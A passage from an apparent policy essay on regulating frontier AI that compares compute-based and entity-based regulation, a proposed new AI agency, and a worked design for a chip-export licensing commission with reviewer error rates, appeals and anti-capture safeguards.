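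| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The rating of mortgage securities resembled the second row, since a bank could take its business to a more generous agency. Multiparty control, in which several parties must consent to a training run, resembles the third. The last row looks best, but its result assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three learned the subject at the same company, they may make the same mistakes, and the panel would do little better than one person. Alternating federal and state bank examiners helped because the two had different habits.

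### Guardrails, large firms and a new agency

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for controls on compute:

- leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone;
- collect as little private information as possible;
- use advance controls only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards;
- review the controls at least every year;
- write limits on the regulator's powers into law where possible.

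One proposal for protecting privacy is for cloud companies to check the identity only of customers who buy a great deal of computing power. They would find these customers using records they already have, such as chip hours. Future technology might let a regulator learn only whether a training run followed the rules. That would protect trade secrets, but the regulator couldn't notice a danger that the rules had missed.

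The yearly review is meant to tighten controls as well as loosen them. For the legal limits, Sastry and colleagues suggest public comment, court review, consumer advocates inside the regulator, and protection for whistle-blowers. Judging by the state offices, an advocate outside the regulator would probably be stronger, because it could take the regulator to court. Binding requirements for public comment and court review would be a real change for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the main American regulator of compute, which is largely exempt from the usual ones.

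*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes choosing whom to regulate by the characteristics of the company rather than the training compute of its models. A company might be covered, for example, if it spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The paper cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. Training compute is also hard to define, because it is unclear whether to count failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Whatever the definition, a company could arrange its training to stay under the threshold.

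They also argue that some dangers come from the company's conduct rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Banks are a better comparison than medicines because a drug doesn't suddenly become riskier after leaving the factory, but a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

A high spending threshold protects start-ups and lets a short-staffed regulator concentrate on the five to ten American companies that matter most. A company might split itself up to stay below the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle that with the common-control tests they already use in banking. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the leaders. The approach may also encourage capture, because a regulator watching so few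 companies would meet the same executives every week, as bank examiners do, and would have few other ways to learn about the technology. Rotating staff between companies would help, though it would sacrifice some of their knowledge.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that Congress should create a new expert agency. By "regulatory debt" they mean the problems that build up when a government keeps applying old laws to technologies those laws weren't written for. Their main example is the June order against Anthropic, which used export law and ended in informal negotiation. The agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data. Its remit would include the last two because AI companies rely on cloud services, app stores and search engines that the United States never regulated properly.

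They reject a popular alternative, an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in the summer of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC supervises it. An AI body without such laws to enforce or an agency supervising it would be weaker. Some critics doubt that even FINRA polices brokers adequately.

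A broad agency may be harder to capture than one devoted to frontier models, since it would hear from several industries that want different things. But it would also have more ways to pressure a company. Officials who wanted a model withdrawn could hint that they would make a merger difficult. If Carpenter is right about how regulators learn, a new agency would also be slow with every company at first, because it wouldn't yet know whose tests to trust. Congress could reduce these delays by moving experienced staff from existing agencies.

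### A worked design for a licensing body

Suppose Congress creates a commission to license sales and rentals of more than 1,000 H100s, or equivalent AI chips, per customer. It gets 400 applications a year and should approve 360 and refuse 40. With one reviewer per application and the error rates in the table, it would wrongly refuse 36 and wrongly approve four. With two reviewers, and a third when they disagree, it would wrongly refuse about ten and wrongly approve about one.

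That accuracy would require 872 reviews a year instead of 400, because each application would need two reviews and the 18% on which the reviewers disagreed would need a third. If the commission had staff for only 600 reviews, more than a quarter of the applications would still be waiting at the end of the year. It could assign one reviewer to repeat customers with good records and two to new or unusually large customers. Incumbents would then get faster answers than entrants, and outsiders might reasonably suspect favouritism.

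A 90-day deadline would limit the wait, but the law also has to specify what happens if the commission misses it. Under automatic approval, companies can win by submitting more paperwork than the staff can read, while under automatic refusal, the commission can block a sale without giving a reason. The design sends late cases to a separate appeals panel, which has 30 days to decide and publishes how many cases it received. The panel would need its own experts, and few are available to staff both bodies.

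The commission publishes each applicant's name, the number of chips and a page of reasons. Only a public advocate with a security clearance sees the whole file, because some of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies or reveal a company's plans. Everyone else has to trust the advocate, which is a good reason to fix the office's budget in law and keep both the commission and the industry from choosing its head.

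The advocate can appeal an approval, just as a company can appeal a refusal. The advocate's appeal holds up an export, because otherwise the chips might be abroad before the panel met. The delay is capped at 14 days to limit how long a competitor could hold up a rival by bringing the advocate a plausible worry. A rental goes ahead during the appeal, because the cloud company can cut the customer off later.

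Staff face a one-year ban on lobbying the commission, and an outside team rechecks a random sample of decisions, including refusals. The research on federal employees suggests that the rechecks would do more than a longer ban. But the engineers qualified to recheck decisions are the same people the commission wants to hire as reviewers, and many will have worked for Nvidia or a cloud company.

Finally, the 1,000-chip threshold expires every two years. If officials cannot agree on a new one, it rises automatically in line with the average size of new commercial data centres. The default matters because one side will always prefer that officials fail to agree. If the licence requirement lapsed instead, chip sellers would try to block its renewal. If the threshold stayed the same, supporters of strict controls would try to block a new one, and ordinary companies would gradually come to need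 licences. The automatic rise would spare growing businesses, but better algorithms would let a customer just below the threshold do more each year, so the commission can halt the rise for one year if it publishes evidence of a specific danger.
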